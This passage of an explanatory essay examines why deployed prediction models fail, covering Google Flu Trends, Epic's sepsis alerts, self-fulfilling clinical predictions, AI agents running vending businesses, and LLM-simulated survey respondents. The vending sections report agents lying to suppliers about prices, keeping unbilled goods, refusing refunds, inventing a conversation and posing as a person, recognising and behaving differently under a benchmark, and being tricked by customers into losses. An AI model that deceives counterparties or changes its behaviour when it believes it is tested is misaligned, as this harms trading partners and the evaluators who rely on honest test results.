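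The basketball searches were a warning, because with so many candidates some will match by luck. If each irrelevant search had a one in a million chance of following the flu figures closely, about 50 out of 50 million would do so, which is more than the model used. Requiring a match in several regions makes such coincidences rarer, but it doesn't exclude a search that becomes popular everywhere each winter for reasons unrelated to flu. The model also had no summer data to learn from, because the CDC reported no figures outside the flu season in those years.

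A high correlation doesn't guarantee small errors. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, point out that estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15, although each estimate is 10 too low.

### A missed pandemic and two years of overestimates

In 2009 a new strain, swine flu, spread outside the usual season, and Google's model underestimated it. Google revised the model that year. The new version used about 160 search terms, according to Katsikopoulos and colleagues.

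The new version's estimates were instead too high, in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* reports that the model overestimated the peak in early 2013 by more than 140 per cent. By then, Google had expanded the service to 29 countries. It revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, and closed the service in 2015.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the model's two years of overestimates than public worry about flu. In June 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a fever. Someone who searched for "flu" might now click on a suggested search for flu treatments, which the model would count as a further sign of illness. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation,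 because Google never published its list of search terms. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that healthy people might search for flu out of worry, and news coverage of the severe 2012–13 season probably had this effect. But a scare lasting a few weeks can't explain two years of errors, and the model hadn't overestimated so persistently after earlier scares.

If the explanation is right, the relation between searches and illness changed because engineers at the same company were improving a different product. The formula's two numbers stayed fixed between revisions, so the model could not adjust.

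Much of the error was easy to correct because an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. In a test on later weeks, Google's estimates were wrong by an average of 0.49 percentage points. A statistical model that used only past CDC figures and the time of year was wrong by 0.31 points, and one that also used Google's estimates and their recent errors was wrong by 0.23. The searches contained information that the official figures lacked, but using it required regular comparison with those figures, which fits the weak reading of the claim.

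*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019) argues that the model's bad reputation is probably undeserved, because the best-known study of its errors followed an unusual season when those errors were much larger than before. A longer comparison that included better seasons still did not favour Google.

### Repeating the last official figure

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a very simple rule, which predicts that this week's percentage will equal the most recent one the CDC has published. They used every week with a Google estimate, from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten regions the CDC used by then.

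That comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it was, because the CDC revises its figures after publishing them and the test used the final versions. With the figures as first published, the average errors were 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google. Always predicting zero would have given an average error of 1.94 points, so both methods were informative. Google's estimates were also available sooner. The CDC publishes the previous week's figure on Fridays, so anyone relying on official figures on a Monday had to use an older one. However, in the years up to 2013, even official figures three weeks old gave better estimates than Google's.

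The simple rule works here, as it did in the world of two regions, because the near future usually resembles the present. It always lags behind a growing epidemic. If the percentage rises from 2.0 to 2.6 and then to 3.3, the rule predicts 2.0 for the second week and 2.6 for the third. But a new strain in July is no harder for it than any other, because it makes no assumption about when flu occurs. A version that instead repeated the figure from the same time in the previous year had an average error of 0.73 points and missed swine flu.

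Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the result to simplicity, arguing that complex models fit chance patterns in past data. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts this and asks whether the rule's real advantage was adaptability. One of the team's own results supports her. They also tested a statistical model with two parameters, refitted every week to the CDC's latest figures, and it did about as well as the rule. With the figures as first published, it did slightly better, with an average error of 0.24 points. The somewhat greater complexity therefore did not reduce accuracy as long as the model was corrected regularly.

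Flu forecasters now use this rule as a benchmark, carrying the latest figure forward and adding a range of uncertainty around it. In the CDC's FluSight programme, research teams submit weekly forecasts of flu hospital admissions for the next few weeks, with a range of probabilities for each. They use statistical models, machine learning and simulations of how infection spreads, and the CDC combines their forecasts into an ensemble. Six of 23 models beat the benchmark in the 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second for accuracy in the first season and fifth in the second, and did worse at longer lead times and when admissions were changing quickly.

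### The Epic sepsis model

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids can save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, built a model to predict sepsis, using records from three healthcare organisations. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set.

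Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the study, published in 2021. The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect scores give 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

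The model sent alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one case. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not promptly received antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the difference from Epic's figures. Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills, which don't reliably show who had it. It had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases.

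Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model depended on what doctors had already done. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took a doctor's suspicion to begin with the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps to detect sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, this happened before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The results depended heavily on which predictions they counted:

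| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff acted as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing before the staff acted. Antibiotics were among its inputs, so its score could rise because a worried doctor had already prescribed them. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it. It can make a model look accurate on old records even if its alerts arrive after the antibiotics, too late to be useful.

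Leakage was probably not the whole explanation. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, and patients' backgrounds and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they counted only predictions made before the staff acted. Early prediction is difficult for any model because the hospital has collected less information by then.

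Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use, with different procedures for responding to its alerts, and had published evidence that it helped patients. This reply is reasonable, because an inaccurate model can still prompt some useful action. The only way to find out whether it helps is to compare what happens to patients with and without it.

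### A revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that fixed some of the faults researchers had criticised and let each hospital adjust the model's parameters using local records. Local adjustment is useful because hospitals differ. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

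*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Counting only predictions made before staff acted, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, it typically alerted staff between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before they showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

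Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The score that caught this share of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. This excluded 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

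The accuracy of the revised model also depends on how researchers measure it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston. The common method takes one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86. But a doctor doesn't know in advance when sepsis will begin and has to judge each alert as it comes. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

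Hospitals often silence further alerts for a while after the first, so that staff don't start to ignore them. When alerts were silenced for eight hours, the AUC in the Boston study fell to 0.53. A false alarm in the morning could suppress a true one in the afternoon. These hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, which may partly explain the poor result. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

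Even a correct prediction may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they recommended antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis that many models are trained on. A model that predicted sepsis four hours before the patient met that definition would still be three hours later than the clinicians' average recommendation.

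### Why treated patients look safe

Even perfect records would contain only what happened to patients under the care they received, but a doctor deciding whether to treat somebody also needs to know what would happen without treatment.

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with an infection. Half of them had low blood pressure when they arrived, which is a danger sign, so doctors gave most of them antibiotics immediately. They usually waited with the others. The numbers in this invented example are:

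| Blood pressure on arrival | Deaths among patients treated immediately | Deaths among patients who waited | Deaths among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 of 900 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
| Normal | 5 of 100 (5%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

A model that predicts death from blood pressure alone will learn the rates in the last column. It will rate patients with low blood pressure as slightly less likely to die than the others, which is correct when patients receive the usual care. But if the hospital uses the model to decide who can wait, it will delay treatment for the people who need it most. If all 1,000 patients with low blood pressure wait, about 400 of them will die instead of 130.

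The records also make the treatment look less effective than it is. Overall, 9.5 per cent of patients treated immediately died, compared with 17.5 per cent of those who waited, a difference of 8 percentage points. The real effect is 30 points for patients with low blood pressure and 10 for the others, an average of 20. The simple comparison understates the benefit by more than half because doctors gave the early treatment mostly to sicker patients. Statisticians call this confounding because the severity of the illness affects both who gets the treatment and who dies.

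In this example, an analyst can remove the confounding by comparing patients with the same blood pressure. That works only if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. If the doctors also treated patients because they looked grey or confused, and nobody wrote that down, the comparison would still be misleading, and more records of the same kind would not help.

A model developed in the 1990s learned from real patient records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals knew this and gave these patients intensive care, which lowered their death rate.

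A doctor's own experience has the same flaw. If she always treats patients with low blood pressure, she never sees what happens to them without treatment, however many years she works. So acting, which Rafiee and Sutton recommend, is not enough. She would also have to vary the treatment for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions influence treatment, which affects what happens to patients. Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. A sepsis alert is meant to do this. If a doctor sees the alert and cures the infection before it becomes sepsis, the prediction turns out wrong because it led to successful treatment.

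The opposite can happen too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with incurable cancer to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to offer it only to patients likely to live long enough to benefit. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

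A hypothetical example shows why the usual checks can miss the harm. Suppose a hospital used to give radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 would survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 would survive that long with treatment and 20 without it. The model predicts survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent, and its AUC is 0.60. If the hospital then follows the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, survival in that group falls to 20 per cent. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died within six months.

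van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under ordinary conditions. They consider a treatment that a hospital previously gave to everyone or to no one, and a model that divides patients into two groups. In their numerical experiments, harmful models kept or improved their AUC without unusually strong treatment effects, sometimes gaining more than 0.1. They also give a real example of the practice that creates the risk. Doctors use scores such as the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer to avoid burdening patients with treatment when the outlook is poor.

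A second check, calibration, compares predicted rates with actual ones. A model is calibrated if 40 per cent of the patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail this check, since only 20 per cent survived. But a model that had helped patients could fail it too. Suppose a model predicts that 40 per cent of a group will die, which prompts doctors to treat them, and only 10 per cent die. The prediction would be badly wrong because the treatment worked.

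van Amsterdam and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If a model is calibrated on the old records and again after the hospital starts to use it, then each group's outcomes are the same as before. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In their setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore made no difference to anyone's outcome. Accuracy after release is a good test of a weather forecast, but for a model that guides treatment it can't separate help from harm.

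The Epic model has a related problem, because its alerts can affect the records used to judge them. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires an order for a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics, and signs of organ trouble. An alert can lead a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics. If the patient has organ trouble from another cause, the case may then count as sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, but they found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. In the Boston study, the model ran silently, so no doctor could react to it, and its AUC per stay was within the same range, which also counts against a large effect.

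### What retraining can make worse

The usual advice for a model that has become inaccurate is to retrain it on recent data. Retraining would have helped Google Flu Trends, because searches had changed and the CDC's figures, which did not depend on Google's estimates, showed by how much. But when a model influences the data used to retrain it, retraining can undo the model's benefits.

Suppose a model correctly learns that 40 per cent of a group of patients die without early treatment. The hospital gives early treatment to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent, and deaths in the group fall to 10 per cent. Engineers then retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts a risk of 10 per cent. The hospital stops treating the group early, and deaths return to 40 per cent. The next retraining reverses the decision. Each version fits the latest data accurately, but every second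 one leads the hospital to withhold a treatment that works.

Online updating would not solve this. Suppose the model shifts its estimate slightly after each patient. While the estimate is above 20 per cent, patients get treatment, few of them die, and the estimate falls. Once it drops below 20 per cent, treatment stops, more patients die, and the estimate rises. It ends up hovering around 20 per cent, with about a third of the patients going untreated:

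⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 10% = 20%

Twice as many patients die as would if the hospital treated them all. The model fits its data well, but it estimates the wrong quantity, the risk under whatever care patients receive.

In the radiotherapy example, retraining reaches a stable point immediately. The new model predicts a 20 per cent survival rate for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is now accurate and gives the hospital more reason to withhold treatment. A policy can be bad even when the prediction behind it is stable. Perdomo and colleagues study when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, and James Liley and colleagues also study how successive updates affect outcomes.

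Developers can avoid the mistake by predicting each patient's risk both with and without treatment, an approach van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. But this requires data on comparable patients who did and did not get the treatment, and a hospital that strictly follows its model will soon have no recent examples of one group or the other.

### Trials of the alerts themselves

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison. A hospital could not ethically withhold antibiotics from patients who clearly have sepsis, but it can randomly choose which staff see the alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test, and call it a cluster-randomised trial because each caregiver is randomised together with all of their patients. If patients were randomised individually, a doctor who had learned from the alerts might also start to treat patients without alerts differently.

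Such a trial compares deaths or days in hospital between the two groups. The result reflects everything that follows from an alert, including earlier antibiotics, doctors who ignore the warning, and time taken from other patients. Label leakage and a mistaken definition of sepsis would not spoil the comparison, because researchers don't have to judge whether each prediction was correct.

Monitoring after release is cheaper but less conclusive. A hospital can compare outcomes before and after it installs a model, but staffing, other treatments and the mix of patients may have changed too. The US and European medicines regulators call for monitoring in their guidance, but van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the guidance for concentrating on predictive accuracy. They want hospitals to consider tracking which patients' treatment changed and what happened to them.

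Evidence from the use of sepsis alerts in hospitals is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the original Epic model. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in an emergency department, led by their co-author Yasir Tarabichi, in which patients received antibiotics sooner when clinicians and pharmacists were shown a sepsis warning. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using Epic's revised model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the revised model reduces deaths, and they call for research on that question.

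## A shop run by an AI agent, simulated and real

Unlike a sepsis model, which only has to raise an alarm, a shopkeeper acts all day on predictions about what will sell, what people will pay and when deliveries will come. In 2025 the start-up Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, then put one in charge of a small shop in a real office. The tasks were nearly the same, so the real shop's problems are a good guide to what the simulation left out.

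### The simulated machine

In the program described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run a vending machine with twelve slots. It can search the web for products and wholesalers, send emails, and check its stock and bank balance. A second agent stands in for a human helper who loads the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. The first agent's input holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it can also save notes. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, with unsold stock counted at cost.

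The wholesalers are real companies, but GPT-4o writes their replies to the agent after the program looks up what each company sells. The goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them.

The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, the number sold per day at that price, and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to the price. Suppose a can costs the agent $1, six sell each day at the reference price of $2, and every 1 per cent added to the price cuts sales by 1.5 per cent. At $2.20, which is 10 per cent higher, the machine sells

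6 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.10) = 5.1 cans a day

The daily profit is then 5.1 × $1.20 = $6.12, compared with $6.00 at the reference price. At $2.50 it falls to $5.63, so the agent should raise the price only a little. The program also adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of goods, and adds random noise. An agent can find good prices by trial and error because the formula stays the same.

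Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. A person who did the task once, in five hours and with no preparation, finished with $844. The other seven models averaged less than the person did, and four of them ended with less than their starting $500.

Results varied widely between runs. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked daily sales and noticed that more people bought at weekends, which the person had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. It tried to load goods that had not arrived, declared the business closed, and wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a cybercrime. Failed runs usually began when the agent read a delivery date in an email and tried to load the goods that morning, instead of waiting a few hours for them to arrive.

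### The office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a real shop to run for about a month. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. One sentence from its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, is about making a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it also appears in a later version of the simulation.

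Anthropic explains that parts of the set-up were still staged. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler, without telling the agent. But the customers were real. They were Anthropic employees who could write to the agent in Slack, a workplace chat program.

The shop lost money. Somebody jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted one too. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The table lists this and other errors beside the matching part of the simulation.

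| What the agent did in the office | What the simulation contained |
|---|---|
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost | Customers who bought only from the machine, so the agent had already paid for everything it sold |
| Handed out discount codes and gave away a tungsten cube | Customers who reacted to the listed price and could not ask for a lower one |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Takings that collected in the machine |
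| Failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans that cost $15 online | No offers from customers |
| Charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where it was free | No rival seller |
| Invented a conversation with a non-existent employee, then claimed to be a person in a blue blazer | Similar breakdowns, such as the emails to the FBI |

The first five errors could hardly have occurred in the simulation, because nobody there could bargain, place a special order, ask where to send the money or get a free drink elsewhere. The last error counts in the simulation's favour, because simulated runs had already shown that a language model can lose touch with the facts when it runs a business for weeks. But the confusion over delivery times that ruined so many simulated runs is not among the problems Anthropic lists.

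Anthropic suspects that the agent gave in so easily because Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives much the same explanation for the behavior of the agents running its seven office machines, which had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in. At each site, customers usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits and paid the $1,000 bill with the credit itself, which left him with about $49,000 in credit without spending any of his own money. Like the ring attacks on KataGo, the trick came from an opponent that the simulation had not included, since it modeled customers with a demand formula.

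Andon Labs accepts that its real machines are a less realistic test because customers try to trick them so often. Few people at a railway station want a tungsten cube or would spend an afternoon persuading a vending machine to lose money. Real experience from an AI company's office comes from unusual customers, so an agent that learned only from it might be too suspicious of ordinary ones.

### How much the comparison proves

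The shop's loss alone does not contradict the simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five simulated runs. If Sonnet 3.7 had the same odds, it had a two-in-five chance of losing money, and Anthropic ran only one shop for one month. The model, the tools and the length of the test also differed. The agent's specific errors are better evidence of the simulation's limits than the loss is, because most of them depended on things the simulation lacked.

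Finding causes is much easier in a simulation than in a real shop, where nobody can repeat the same month with the same employees. Backlund and Petersson could restart their simulation from the same position and change one thing at a time. When they removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, and when they gave it a larger memory, it did worse.

That makes the second phase of the experiment, in which almost everything changed at once, harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 had replaced the old model. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before promising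 a customer anything.

Anthropic also gave the agent a boss, a second agent that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But the boss granted requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled while store credits doubled. The boss ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the boss.

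Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the changes that helped most. That is plausible, since they directly address the errors of the first phase, but a better model might have made fewer of those errors anyway. The employees who shopped there had also changed their behavior. They had grown tired of pressing for discounts and found other ways to test the agents, such as a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Both agents were ready to sign until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals.

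The set-ups from both phases did badly with new customers when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test them. According to Futurism, an AI shopkeeper and its AI boss, with $1,000 between them, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the reporters had talked the machine into giving away its entire stock. The reporters were trying to break it, so a newsroom using the shop normally might have done less damage. Still, some of the improvement at Anthropic may have come from its employees losing interest.

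### Putting the real shop into the simulation

Andon Labs used its experience with the real machines to rebuild the simulation as *Vending-Bench 2*. The new version includes suppliers who overcharge or try to switch the goods, late deliveries, wholesalers that go out of business, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders, and has a full simulated year. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end.

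Andon Labs' changes to the simulation address only some of what went wrong in the real shops. Simulated customers can now demand refunds, but the company's list of improvements does not mention customers who haggle or place absurd special orders. Most of the added problems come from suppliers, although customers caused the worst losses in the offices.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. These scores are not comparable with the $2,218 from the first version, which had different rules and shorter runs. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best score.

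The simulated shop stays the same while the models change, so the scores help answer the question that Project Vend left open. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 made $35 and Grok 4.7 made $10,537. At least in simulation, then, a better model can make far more money without any new tools. But a newer model does not always make more than the one before it, since Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235 and its predecessor, Opus 5, made $11,182.

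Some of the money came from lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it paid $1.00, and the simulated supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. A real supplier might fall for a false price once, but it could ask for an invoice, and a real customer could dispute the payment with a bank. If the simulator leaves out such consequences, a score that counts only the bank balance rewards dishonesty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that Opus 5's result, which also involved made-up supplier bids, does not prove the model would behave the same way in a live business.

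Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test. 新智元 quotes it recalling from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. The agent suspected a trap when a supplier closed, and it took a customer's complaint for an exam question. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. It came twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. Even so, once a simulator's design is public, later models may learn it from their training data, and the test then partly measures how they behave when they think they are being tested.

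### A shop with staff and a lease

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent built on Claude models. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off. Fortune (2026) explains that the shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

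After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about as much. Luna was asking $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25. However, rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, almost twice the shop's revenue. A human manager might have lost money there too, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop for comparison.

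Luna was also a very lenient manager. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, and Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. The simulated agents behaved very differently, cheating suppliers and refusing refunds, although several of them were Claude models too. The simulation had no employees, so it could not show how an agent would treat them.

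Other real trials are harder to judge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the first two weeks of an AI-run café in Stockholm, when curiosity probably brought in many of the customers. In Andon Labs' newest benchmark, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and try to make a profit in the real world instead of a simulator. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. These results are early, since new businesses usually spend money before they earn any.

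### Whose learning it was

In both phases of Project Vend, people learned more reliably from the shop than the agent did. Anthropic did not train a model specifically to run a shop, so the agent could learn on the job only from its input, including any notes it looked up. This sometimes worked, as when an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items and the agent started a service for them. But after another employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, then was offering them again within days.

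Luna had the same trouble. It wrote an attendance policy for the shop and then lost track of it, though the policy was still in its records. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts before someone at Andon Labs noticed that Luna wasn't using the policy and told it to search its memory for any relevant policies. Luna then recommended dismissal, and human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs turned the episode into a simulated test and gave the same decision to seven AI models.

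This pattern supports Javed's complaint that people end up making the corrections. Anthropic compares the compulsory checks to the procedures that give a company an institutional memory, but its staff wrote the checks and also had to work out that the agent needed to see what its stock had cost.

It is less clear that an agent would have done better by updating its own parameters. Customers thanked it for a discount immediately, while the loss showed up later in the accounts. The agent that sold the $50 credits was also rating each customer's "trust" in every message, because a customer had asked it to, and it seemed to give those ratings more weight than profit. An agent that learned from thanks and trust ratings would have become more generous. Anthropic suggests that developers could instead use reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions. Someone would still have to decide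 which decisions count as sound, because an agent that learned only from its bank balance might learn to lie to its suppliers, as some simulated shopkeepers did.

Researchers could measure the agent's own learning by running two copies of a model in the same kind of shop, with the same tools, and letting only one keep its notes from earlier months. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of vending businesses, mentions tests of whether agents turn accumulated experience into reusable skills. Project Vend did not compare two copies this way, and its developers kept changing the set-up, so nobody can tell how much of the second phase's improvement came from the agent's own learning.

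## Language models used to predict what people will do

Andon Labs' simulated shop used a formula to simulate its customers, and the real customers did many things the formula left out. A language model might simulate them better, because it has trained on an enormous amount of text in which people say what they want and argue about it. Sutton thinks this is hopeless. In the August 2026 interview, he told his hosts at Sequoia Capital that he had talked to them about investing and cared what was going on in their minds, but that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". Several teams have compared models' imitations of people with what those people said or did. The results depend heavily on whether the model predicts a group or an individual.

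### Simulated survey answers

In silicon sampling, a researcher simulates a survey by describing a person to a language model, perhaps a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and asking it to answer a question as that person would. Repeating this with a few hundred descriptions that together match the population produces a full set of answers. Some researchers give the model only demographic facts, while others include an interview transcript or a real person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The model isn't updated during the survey, so its only information about the particular person is in the input, and everything else it uses comes from the older text it was trained on.

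The most favourable evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show a message to some participants and measure its effect by comparing their answers with those of participants who did not see it. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects, then had GPT-4 simulate the participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, whose results GPT-4 could not have learned in training.

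The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size. This doesn't lower the correlation, but a researcher who used the predicted effect to plan an experiment would recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed, because the number required to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with those of human forecasters worked better than either alone.

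### Interviews with 1,052 people

Predicting an individual requires more information than age and voting record. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person. The test included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

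People don't always agree with themselves. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time. The simulations matched the original answers 69 per cent of the time, so Park and colleagues scaled the result:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

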